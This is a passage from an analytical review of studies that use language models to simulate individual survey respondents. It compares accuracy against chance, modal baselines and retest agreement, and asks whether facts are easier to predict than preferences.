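A raw score is hard to interpret without these comparisons. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models achieve only 30–40% accuracy when simulating individuals in international social surveys from more than 30 countries. That is lower than the 50% in the residents' study, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that *SocioBench* doesn't compare the models with a simpler predictor. Its models could therefore be doing better or worse than those in that study.

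In the table below, a dash means the figure is unavailable. The residents' baseline is the minimum inferred earlier from the fine-tuning results. Ku and colleagues put chance at about 25%, but the answer options they list imply about 21%.

| Study and information in the prompt | Options per question | Chance | Modal baseline | Best score | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, life history and ten answers | – | 21.1% | over 46.5% | 49.7% | – |
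| Ku and colleagues, demographics and 28 answers | 3 to 11 | about 21% | 46.6% | 52.1% | – |
| Park and colleagues, demographics | – | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey answers | – | 35% | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, American attitudes, demographics | – | – | – | 58.9% | – |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, values in 63 countries, demographics | – | – | – | 27.7% | – |
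| Wang and colleagues, international surveys | – | – | – | 30–40% | – |
| Peng and colleagues, over 500 answers (closeness, not exact match) | – | 62.9% | – | 74.8% | – |

Where the chance level is known, none of the best scores is close to it. The clearest results near chance come from models that received only the question, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 24.0% in the residents' study. Scores near the modal baseline are much more common. They include the American simulations based on demographics, Gemma3 in Taiwan and apparently the best prompted model in the residents' study, although the exact baseline for that study is unknown. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss scored modestly above the modal baseline in Taiwan.

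Only the American simulations from interviews and survey answers were well above both chance and the modal baseline. The simulations from demographics, as calculated earlier, closed only about 5% of the gap between the modal baseline and retest agreement. The same formula gives a much larger share for the richer simulations:

interview and survey answers: (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2, or about 67%

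If chance replaced the modal baseline, these shares would rise from 5% to 57% and from 67% to 85%, and the simulations from demographics would look more than halfway to people's own consistency.

The best prompted model in the residents' study was at most 3.2 points above the baseline. If residents would repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, the model closed less than 10% of the gap between the baseline and that repeat rate. If they would repeat only 60%, it closed less than a quarter.

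## How much does a fuller account of a person add?

In Park and colleagues' study of American adults, all the simulations used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, and answered the same questions. Only the information about the person in the prompt varied, so the study isolates the effect of a fuller account unusually well.

### Two hours with an automated interviewer

A recruitment firm found the participants through an opt-in online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In the summer of 2024, each participant did the interview, followed by the General Social Survey, a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games and five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round. The sample consists of the 1,052 who finished both rounds, and it was somewhat more educated,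 more female and more Democratic than the quotas specified. People who will talk to a machine for two hours and return two weeks later may be unusually articulate or consistent, which would make them easier to simulate.

The interview used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a programme of long interviews with people across the United States. Park and colleagues wanted a script written by other researchers so that they couldn't tailor it to their own tests, even unintentionally. The script had 99 questions, each with a time limit, and a language model added about 82 follow-up questions per person. For example, someone who mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about their favourite trails.

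Only part of the interview was a life history in the ordinary sense. The opening question about the person's life story had a limit of about ten minutes. The rest of the script covered family, neighbourhood, work, health, money, religion, race and policing, with just over five minutes set aside for political views.

### What each kind of information added

The table shows how well each input predicted people's answers. The second column shows how well the same predictions matched the answers people gave two weeks later. Personality error is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual scores on five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Games error is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

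| What the model received | Survey accuracy | Accuracy against later answers | Personality error | Games error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 60.3% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
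| *For comparison:* random answers | 35% | – | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Models given an interview with a person scored nine points higher on the survey than models given the person's demographics. A paragraph in the person's own words gave no improvement over demographics, so personal detail doesn't always help. People describing themselves to a stranger tend to mention their family and hobbies, which reveal little about their confidence in banks or their views on the death penalty.

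The interview and the other survey answers did equally well alone, and together they did about three points better than either, so each must contain some information that the other lacks. The survey answers had the advantage of including answers to questions closely related to the target question. For instance, when the model predicted a person's view of premarital sex, its input included their view of sex between young teenagers.

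Part of the gain from survey answers also seems to be temporary. When simulations were scored against people's later answers instead of their original ones, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for simulations based on survey answers and 2.1 points for those based on survey answers and an interview, but only 0.1 points for those based on demographics. The gain from adding survey answers to the interview shrank from 3.3 points to 2.2. The survey answers in the prompt came from the same sitting as the original target answers, so both probably reflected some of the person's mood or answering habits that day.

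How good the personality results look depends on the measure. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the simulation's five, which shows whether the simulation got the shape of that person's profile right. The correlation rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with both inputs, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. The 0.73 is less impressive than it seems, because many people's profiles probably have a similar shape. Simulations using demographics had an average error no lower than that from giving everyone the sample's average scores. Measured by average error, using both inputs closed about half the gap between giving everyone those average scores and people's own retest.

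In the economic games, which involved real money, richer information didn't help. In one game, the participant decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In another, four players each decided how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. No simulation did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Measured by correlation, simulations built from richer information did slightly worse than those built from demographics or a self-description.

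The transcripts contained little evidence of how people would play. When the researchers had Opus 5.5 search 200 of them, it found none that stated this and only 5.5% that gave some basis for inferring it. They suggest that an interview can reveal the values people express without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This limits what the survey results show, since a simulation can reproduce someone's questionnaire answers and still predict their behavior poorly.

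### Finding an answer and working one out

A transcript can help a model in two ways. The first is retrieval, where the model finds an answer the person has already given, perhaps to a different question. Someone asked about their health might say that they are too ill to work, which also answers a survey question about employment. The second is inference, where the model combines what the person said with general knowledge. For example, a participant who says they are in school full-time probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor at work.

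To see how common each was, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and check them against all 150 scored questions. Participants had stated 10.5% of their answers outright. The model rated another 31% as inferable with reasonable confidence, for a total of about four in ten. Coverage was much higher for facts than for political attitudes.

Some of the inferred answers are nearly certain, and others are educated guesses. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years and so almost certainly had no supervisor. The model inferred another participant's view on the death penalty from their statement that they were very liberal in almost all situations. It could have made this second inference without a life history, because the demographic prompt also included the person's ideology. The four-in-ten figure therefore overstates how often the model reasoned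 from the events of someone's life to an opinion.

On the remaining questions, where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, interview simulations still beat demographic ones by five points. In an earlier test on 59 participants, the researchers dropped the 80 questions that participants were most likely to have answered outright, and interview simulations still had a normalised accuracy of 0.79, against 0.71 for demographic ones. The researchers conclude that retrieval and inference don't fully explain the gain.

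Ordinary background information probably contributes to the nine-point gain. The interview asked about religion, education, income, marriage and housing, which the demographic prompt left out. The study didn't include a longer list of demographics among its five inputs, so it can't show how much of the gain a one-page form would provide. The model may also pick up many hints that are each too weak to count as a basis for inference.

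### How much of the interview was necessary?

The researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 of the participant's words on average. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the transcript kept about three quarters of the full transcript's advantage over demographics. They also had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking but kept the content. Accuracy with the bullet points was 68.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from what people said.

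Park and colleagues suggest that once the model has the relevant information, further details barely change its predictions. This plateau applies to more material of the same kind. The last 80% of the interview raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while adding survey answers to the complete interview raised it by more than three. A researcher who already has a reasonable interview would probably gain more by asking different questions than by asking for a longer life story.

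Because the deletion was random, the remaining fifth still contained fragments from every part of the script. Keeping only the first 24 minutes, which are mostly about the person's life and family, would have been closer to a test of biography alone and might have had a very different effect.

### Who stands to gain

Five of the study's eleven authors have a financial interest in simulation. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded Prior Foundry, which uses AI to simulate populations. The group designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the later revisions afterwards.

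The study has some safeguards. The researchers registered the comparison between interviews and demographics in advance, although they added the survey-based simulations later. They prominently reported the failure on the economic games. Other academics can apply for the participants' survey answers and the simulations' predictions and recalculate the scores. However, the interviews are withheld for privacy, so outsiders can't easily rerun the most important part of the study.

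### Older Europeans and their earlier answers

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested whether richer information also helps a much smaller model. It simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using a large European survey on health, ageing and retirement. Bernstein and Kamphorst co-authored both this study and the American one. The other four authors work for the insurer AXA, which helped fund the American study, so this isn't an independent replication.

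The researchers wrote two descriptions of each person, one with seven demographic facts and the other with those facts plus the rest of the person's earlier answers, about 175 in total. The survey's privacy rules prohibited cloud services, so they ran Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on their own machines. They withheld one question at a time and had the model predict the answer. Five of the questions were about retirement and money, such as how much financial risk the person would take, and ten were about other topics, such as health, memory and job satisfaction.

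The researchers scored the 12 of 15 questions that had categorical answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it predicts an option with the share of people choosing that option whom it correctly identifies. Average F1 across these questions rose from 0.34 with demographics to 0.46 with the earlier answers. A random forest trained on other people's answers to the same questions averaged 0.50. On the three numerical questions, the correlation between predictions and people's answers also rose, for example from 0.08 to 0.28 for their expectation of working full-time after 63. The version with the earlier answers matched or beat the demographic one on every question.

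The size of the gain depended heavily on the question. F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.67 for whether people needed help reading medical instructions, but stayed at 0.59 for whether their memory had changed since the last interview. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from the prompt and left closely related ones in, so some of the larger gains may come from those related questions. They had no retest and report no modal baseline, which makes it hard to say how good an F1 of 0.46 is.

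More information about a person also did little to make the model err as people do. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly every demographic simulation gave the correct answer of €2,420, while many real respondents made mistakes or said they didn't know. The richer simulations made a few more errors, but still far fewer than the real respondents.

The researchers then tried to reproduce an older American finding about how financial knowledge, attention to the future and tolerance of risk jointly affect retirement saving. Only the simulations with many survey answers showed a statistically significant three-way interaction like the original one. They also showed an interaction that the original study hadn't found, and reversed the direction of another. A researcher who didn't already know the human result could not have told the real pattern from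 the false ones.

### Rebuilding a life from fifteen rounds of a survey

Unlike the previous two studies, *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed people through time. It reconstructed the lives of 100 people from 15 rounds of Understanding Society, a British survey that returns to the same households. Its system, LifeMem, turns survey answers into dated statements about life events. For each new question, it retrieves the five most relevant statements, with a preference for recent ones, and adds them to the prompt. It also trains a separate LoRA for each person and updates it after every round, so that the model's weights reflect that person's accumulated history.

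The researchers tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the simulated distribution of answers with the real one using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence fell from 7.15 with a static demographic profile to 4.93 with the full history in the prompt and 3.45 with LifeMem. Differences between members of the same group also became more realistic. The researchers didn't report how often a simulation matched the person it represented, so these results don't show that a life trajectory makes simulations of individuals more accurate.

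Even the group results call for caution. In one control, giving Llama randomly chosen events lowered the divergence to 5.57, while retrieving relevant events from the person's life lowered it to 5.29. Random events therefore achieved about 85% of ordinary retrieval's improvement over the static profile, and the proportion was nearly the same for the other two models. Much of the benefit may come from giving each simulation some varied detail, whether or not it is relevant to the question. LifeMem did clearly better than random events, so its training on each person's history seems to help further.

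For Llama with retrieval alone, the measures improved as the number of retrieved events rose to about 20, but not consistently after that. As with the shortened American interviews, a modest amount of text gave most of the benefit.

### Why 73% in one study and 50% in the other?

The best simulations scored 72.8% in the American study, while the best prompted model in Chen and colleagues' study of Chinese residents scored 49.7%. The American questions had fewer options and a higher modal baseline, which explains some of this 23.1-point difference.

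These two differences overlap, since adding options to a question usually lowers the share of people who give the most common answer. The baseline is the better guide because it reflects both the number of options and how much people agree. It can account for at most 12.8 (59.3 − 46.5) of the 23.1 points. That leaves at least 10.3 points, the difference between beating the baseline by 13.5 points and beating it by at most 3.2.

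The published results also rule out some other explanations for most of the remaining gap:

- **A better model.** GPT-4o reached 68.3% on the American data in an earlier analysis, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, reached 49.1% on the residents.
- **More survey answers.** The American prompts could include well over 100 of them and the Chinese ones only ten. But the American interview beat the modal baseline by 10.1 points without any survey answers at all.
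- **A longer life history.** The residents' prompts may have contained shortened profiles. Judging by the American results, though, shortening a transcript or summarising it costs only a point or two, provided that what remains covers the same topics.

The content of the interviews is a more promising explanation. The American interviewer asked people about their politics, party, religion and views on race, and the survey covered many of the same subjects. A party label alone can't explain the result, because the demographic prompts already included party and ideology and beat the modal baseline by only about one point. But someone explaining their political views for five minutes provides far more information than a label. The overlap between the interview and the survey also matters, since keeping the 27 near-duplicate questions would have raised the interview's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

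The residents' life histories, by contrast, may have contained little about parking or the cost of lifts. Chen and colleagues could check by counting how many of the residents' answers their life histories state or imply, as Park and colleagues did. If the share is far below four in ten, the residents' prompts probably lacked the relevant information, and a different interview could raise accuracy without changing the model.

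The models had probably also learned more about American opinion in training. Opus 5.5 matched the modal baseline when given only demographics, without being told which answers were most common. In the residents' study, models given only the question scored at least nine points below the baseline. Researchers and journalists have written about American attitudes to guns, religion and welfare for decades, but a model has little to learn from about how one Chinese neighbourhood wants to divide the cost of a lift.

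Because the starting points differ so much, the gains from the interviews are a fairer comparison than the final scores. The interviews added 5.6 points on average in the Chinese study and nine in the American one, a much smaller difference than the one between the final scores. Even this comparison is loose, because the American gain is over demographics and the Chinese gain is over no information about the person.

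However, language models don't always do well on national topics. Ku and colleagues' survey in Taiwan was about national politics, and the prompts included related answers, yet the best model beat the modal baseline by only 5.5 points. A model's familiarity with a country's politics may matter as much as whether the topic is national or local.

Language could contribute too. The residents spoke Mandarin, whereas Park and colleagues worked entirely in English and say their results may not hold in other languages or cultures. If a poor grasp of Chinese were the main problem, models from Chinese developers should have had a clear advantage, but GLM-5 and Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence, since all three models may handle Chinese well and still know little about the community.

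The existing data can't separate the effects of interview content, topic, country and language, because all four changed at once. Park and colleagues could isolate the effect of topic by asking their participants about local matters, such as parking or shared repairs, and predicting the answers from the interviews they already have. Chen and colleagues could ask their residents questions from a national Chinese survey. If accuracy relative to the modal baseline rose sharply on the national questions, the difficulty would come more from the choice of local topics than from predicting preferences from a life history.

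## Are facts easier to predict than preferences?

Chen and colleagues attribute the 50% plateau to the difficulty of inferring subjective preferences from biography, which implies that facts should be easier to predict. This is plausible because a life history can include a fact or make it nearly certain, but preferences rarely follow from it so directly.

Two residents might both be 70 and live on the fifth floor of a building without a lift, with bad knees and small pensions, yet disagree about how to pay for one. One thinks the upper floors should pay more because they will use it most. The other thinks everyone should pay equally because the neighbours have always split the cost of repairs. Both views make sense given the same circumstances, so even understanding those perfectly wouldn't reveal who holds which view.

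But the contrast between facts and preferences mixes up three properties that can vary separately:

- Whether the prompt contains the answer. A life history may leave out a fact, and it may state a preference, for example if the resident complained to the interviewer about paying for a lift they never use.
- Whether answers follow group lines. In the United States, a person's party reveals a lot about their view of gun control. It probably reveals much less about how they would divide a repair bill.
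- Whether the person has a settled view. Some people pick an option on the spot and would pick another next month.

### Facts and attitudes in the American interviews

The most informative comparison comes from Park and colleagues, who sorted their 150 scored survey questions into four themes: 67 on political attitudes and voting, 30 on social and moral attitudes, 35 on facts and behaviours, and 18 on how people describe themselves, such as how happy they are or what class they belong to. They analysed the 44 statements of the personality questionnaire separately.

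Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare themes, since some questions have more options or more lopsided answers than others. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the simulations and the people choose each option. If they match on 80% of answers and would match on 60% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5. A simulation that gives everyone the same answer gets a κ of zero, however common that answer is.

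| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Other survey answers | Interview and survey answers | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviours | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
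| Personality statements | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

With an interview in the prompt, facts were much easier to predict than attitudes. With other survey answers in the prompt instead, attitudes were slightly easier. With demographics alone, κ for attitudes was twice as high as for facts, although both were low. This makes sense, since the demographic prompt included party and ideology but not the details of work, income and family that the interview covered.

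Raw accuracy overstates how well models predict facts and behaviours from demographics alone. Accuracy was 65%, compared with 62% for political attitudes, but a κ of 0.08 means that almost all of that 65% came from answers that most people share. Facts and behaviours also had the highest accuracy of any theme with every other kind of prompt, so a researcher looking only at accuracy would conclude that facts are always easier to predict.

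Interviews predicted self-descriptions, such as how happy someone feels or which class they think they belong to, about as well as they predicted facts. This was probably because people talked about their health, money and religion in the interview. Nobody else can check these self-descriptions, so the result doesn't fit the idea that subjective answers are the hard ones to predict.

The interviews and the survey answers also helped with different topics. Predictions from interviews were more accurate by 4.6 points on background and work, and by 3.6 points on religion, class and well-being. Predictions from survey answers were more accurate by 3.2 points on gender, sexuality and family, by 2.6 on confidence in institutions and by 2.1 on civil liberties. In every part of the survey, predictions from both were more accurate than predictions from either alone.

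Giving the model some of the person's other attitudes along with the interview also shrank the difference between facts and political attitudes, from 0.18 with the interview alone to 0.08. Part of the remaining difference arises because people repeat their factual answers more consistently than their political ones, since κ reached 78% of its retest value for facts and 73% for political attitudes. It reached only 65% for social and moral attitudes, so a real gap may remain there.

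### Facts that the rest of a life doesn't reveal

Some facts are much easier to predict than others. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German household survey, then tested it on another 13,000. Each history was a dated list of events, such as finishing school, changing jobs, marrying or receiving a diagnosis.

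Given the list up to some point, the model had to name the next event. It chose the right one of 20 types 61.6% of the time, and got both the type and the person's age right 35.3% of the time. XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Peng and colleagues also used, got the type right nearly as often (58.2%) but got both right much less often (15.0%).

All of these events are facts that someone else could check, but some were far easier to predict than others. The model learned that the end of military service almost always follows its start. Divorce was hard to predict. When death was the next event, the model predicted it only 29.8% of the time, and usually predicted a diagnosis instead.

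In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to identify an event deleted from a completed life. This is closer to filling in a survey answer, because the event has already happened. The model named the right type of event 83.0% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for the end of education or military service. Changes in relationships were much harder to recover. Schools and armies impose a fixed order on events, so the rest of the life leaves few possibilities for the missing one. A divorce is also a fact, but the surrounding events usually give fewer clues to it.

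Some survey questions are about facts that leave even fewer traces. In December 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults questions that other researchers had submitted. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, then had GPT-5.2 simulate the same people from their demographics, party, ideology and 2024 vote. Across 305 answer options, the share of simulated people who chose an option differed from the share of real people who did by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

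One of the largest errors, 30 points, was on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. This is mostly a factual matter, although "inadequate" involves some judgement. The prompt gave no way to determine whether a particular person's doctor had treated them badly, but that can't fully explain the error, because the test compared only totals. The model only had to estimate how many people had received poor care.

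### Attitudes that follow group lines

In the same test, the model did best on divisive political attitudes. Its average error was 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, and 3.8 on interest in visiting an imaginary theme park called "Trump Land". By topic, the error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. This pattern would be surprising if facts were generally easier to predict than attitudes.

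Morris and Leff explain the ranking by how much people write about a topic and how closely opinions on it follow demographics and party. The prompt included each person's 2024 vote, which is a strong clue to their view of a Trump theme park. This explanation is reasonable, but the ranking may also partly reflect the format of the questions. Errors per option tend to be smaller on questions with more options, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fall short.

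A test on individuals supports the same explanation. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Debate.org, a website where people took sides in debates between 2007 and 2018. The propositions included "There is a god", "Euthanasia should be legal" and "Bishops are more valuable than knights in chess". Some of these could be true or false, but the task was to predict whether a user agreed, and only the user's own vote records that.

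Nine fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, predicted the most recent fifth of each user's votes. They did this with no information about the user, with only the user's demographics, with only the user's earlier votes, or with both. The researchers removed earlier votes on propositions that closely resembled the one being tested. The table shows average accuracy across the nine models, where chance is 50%.

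| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 51.8% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Sports | 47.8% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Games | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Entertainment | 51.3% | 49.9% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Arts | 47.9% | 50.2% | 54.3% | 51.0% |

None of these questions is about a person's circumstances, yet accuracy with both demographics and earlier votes as inputs ranged from 66% on religion to about 51% on the arts. Some subjective answers are therefore fairly predictable, while others are almost unpredictable. Demographics helped most on religion and politics, where beliefs tend to correlate with group membership. They helped little on sports or games, where only earlier votes improved accuracy.

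However, the demographics included users' religious and political outlook. Someone who describes themselves as agnostic has nearly answered the question of whether there is a god. So the score on religion is high partly because religious views differ between groups, and partly because the prompt contained something close to the answer.

The low scores are also too imprecise to rank. The test included only 375 votes on games and 242 on the arts, so a score of 53% on games is barely distinguishable from chance. When Malone and colleagues had the nine models vote on each prediction, accuracy rose to 72.1% on religion but only to 53.9% on games. Combining the models might have helped more on games if each had been too weak to use the information it had, so the users' demographics and earlier votes probably contained little information about their views on games.

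Answers about religion were also relatively easy to predict in *SocioBench*, the international benchmark that gave models only demographics. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 35.3% on health to 44.3% on citizenship. Because the topics have different numbers of options, it is fairer to compare them after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing. Religion then ranks first, at 19.9 points above chance, followed by citizenship at 18.4, and national identity ranks last at 13.3. This is weak evidence about facts and preferences, since the questionnaires mix the two and a topic could score higher simply because people's answers to it are more alike.

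Relying on group differences also causes errors, because models exaggerate them. On 92 political and social questions, Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between people's answers and their ideology. The correlation was 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.43 in simulations based on interviews. Models could predict many typical liberals and conservatives correctly this way, but they would be wrong about people who disagree with their own side.

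### Clear cases, close trade-offs and firm rules

Privacy decisions show how much predictability can vary even among preferences of the same kind. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used one language model to turn a person's earlier answers into a short description and another to predict the person's other answers from it. In one of their data sets, 1,737 people in Britain judged whether a smart home assistant should share particular information with particular recipients.

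The predictions were right for 50 of 54 people on whether the assistant could share their thermostat history with an entertainment app that supplies things like *Star Wars* quotes, but for only 41 of 58 on whether it could share their sleeping hours with a health and fitness app. The researchers' explanation is that the entertainment app has no obvious need for the data, while the fitness app offers a real benefit that people weigh differently against their privacy.

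The thermostat question was easy to predict mainly because most people gave the same answer. Of the 54 people asked, 47 found sharing unacceptable, so predicting "unacceptable" for everyone would have been right 47 times. Using the personal descriptions added only three correct predictions.

On the sleep question, the predicted share of people who would accept was 25 points off. The model's predictions were wrong for 17 of 58 people, so nearly all of those errors must have gone in the same direction. The model apparently misjudged how people in general weigh this trade-off, not just which individuals see it differently.

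Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of information in the description. On this data set, it was 87% when the description used a person's other data-sharing decisions, but 67% when it used their general attitudes to privacy and security. On a data set about biometric authentication, such as fingerprints and voice prints, the same change lowered accuracy from 63% to 50%. Fawaz and colleagues call the decisions "behavioral", but many of them are judgements about what would be acceptable, which makes them preference questions in the sense used here. So some preferences predicted new answers much better than others did. The data-sharing questions also had nearly identical wording, which made it easier to generalise from one to the next.

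Some people were much easier to predict than others. In the data set on smart assistants, accuracy exceeded 90% for more than 40% of respondents. The researchers compared descriptions of the most and least predictable people in all five data sets and found that predictable people tended to follow firm rules, such as never sharing their location. One less predictable person was willing to share her fingerprints, which she considered risky, but not her voice print, which she considered useful.

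She may have had a settled view even though her combination of answers was unusual, and she might give the same answers a month later. The researchers didn't ask people twice, so they can't tell firm but unusual preferences from answers made up on the spot.

The American study did ask people twice. κ between their first and second answers was 0.56 for political attitudes and 0.62 for social ones, not much below the 0.63 for facts. This suggests that unstable attitudes explain little of the difference between 0.28 and 0.46 in the simulations from interviews. Instability may matter more for the personality statements, where people were least consistent and the simulations did worst.

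### How people trade income against a longer life

If language models had a special difficulty with subjective preferences, they should do badly at predicting which of two lives people would rather have. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a broad sample of Americans and GPT-5.4. Each choice was between two life stories, several paragraphs long, that covered things like work, family, friendships and the person's death. The researchers randomly varied details such as household income and age at death (between 60 and 90). They ran the model before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned them from its training text.

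Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time. The model agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. People agreed with their own earlier choice 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later.

The model also came fairly close to the rate at which people trade income for other things. The researchers estimated how strongly each detail affected choices, then divided the effect of a longer life by the effect of a higher income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, longevity affected its choices 1.84 times as strongly as it affected people's, and income 1.27 times as strongly. Its choices therefore implied giving up about 1.45 times as much income for a longer life as people would (1.84 / 1.27), and about 0.69 times as much to avoid hardship at work. Neither difference was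 statistically significant, though the estimates are imprecise.

When the model reasoned before answering, it predicted choices better but did worse at this trade-off. It valued longevity about 2.3 times as much as people did, a significant difference. So a model can predict which life people prefer without weighing the parts of that life as they do. The researchers suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on intuition than on deliberation.

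All of this concerns typical preferences, and Abdel Haq and colleagues write that whether models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish". Their figures still show how much more accurate a model could be if it knew individual preferences. They estimate that in an average pair of lives, 80% of people truly prefer one and 20% the other, and that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. A model that always knew the majority's preference would then match about 71% of choices. A model that knew each person's own preference would match about 85%, which is the 70% of choices that aren't random plus half of the rest.

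GPT-5.4's 66–68% is close to what it would get by always predicting the majority's preference. To do much better, it would have to identify the people who disagree with the majority. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like work, money and risk. Neither addition helped noticeably. So the model could predict fairly well what most people value, but not which people valued something else. A long interview might reveal more, but the study didn't test one.

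### Which explanation fits best?

How much the prompt reveals about the answer explains these results better than whether the question is about a fact or a preference. In the American study, attitudes were easier to predict than facts when the prompt contained demographics, and facts were easier when it contained an interview. A fixed difference in difficulty between facts and preferences could not produce that reversal. The privacy study also supports this explanation, because people's other sharing decisions predicted their choices much better than their general attitudes did.

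How closely answers follow group lines determines how much a short label helps predict them. Knowing someone's party helps a lot in predicting their opinion of a Trump theme park, but is almost useless for predicting whether they received poor medical care. How settled people's views are limits how well any method can predict their answers, but in the American study this differed too little between facts and attitudes to explain the gap.

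Facts being easier to predict than preferences is still a reasonable rule of thumb when a model has only a life history to work from. People telling their life story mention their jobs, families and illnesses, but they have less reason to explain how neighbours should divide a bill. Asking the two 70-year-olds how they split the last repair bill, and whether they thought that was fair, would probably do more to tell them apart than another hour of questions about their childhoods.

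Scoring factual and preference questions separately would therefore not be enough to explain the plateau in the Chinese residents' study. Chen and colleagues would also need to separate the questions whose answers the life histories state or imply from the rest. If the models did badly even on preferences that the life histories clearly implied, the researchers' explanation would look much stronger.

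## How predictable are anyone's answers?

Even a model that made perfect use of a life history would get some answers wrong, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The plateau may therefore come partly from the residents' inconsistency and partly from the models. How much comes from each depends on how often people change their answers and how much the prompt reveals about the residents.

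### Why people contradict themselves

Political scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about survey answers that change over time. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a study that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated only weakly between rounds. He concluded that many people had no real attitude on these issues and answered more or less at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 critique, describes the strong version of this thesis as the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes on public policy. It rejects that claim, partly because answers can vary over time without being random.

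In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people hold several competing ideas about an issue, rather than none, and answer from whichever ones are at the top of their mind. The same person can therefore sincerely give different answers at different times, and none of them is the one true answer. For example, a resident might think about her bad knees on Monday and vote for a lift, then think about her small pension on Thursday and vote against it.

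A third group attributes unstable answers to flaws in the questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy, so that random errors partly cancelled out. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and with enough questions they approached the stability of party identification. This suggests that people have real preferences that single questions measure badly. However, a single question about party identification can be as stable as a 25-question scale, so measurement error can't fully explain why answers to single issue questions are unstable.

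In 53 online surveys, Jenke and King (2026, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*) asked people the same two-option question twice within minutes, with other questions in between. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates described by lists of attributes. On average, 23.0% of people changed their answer, and Jenke and King blame neither the public nor the questionnaire for this. When they improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey, instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for two, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

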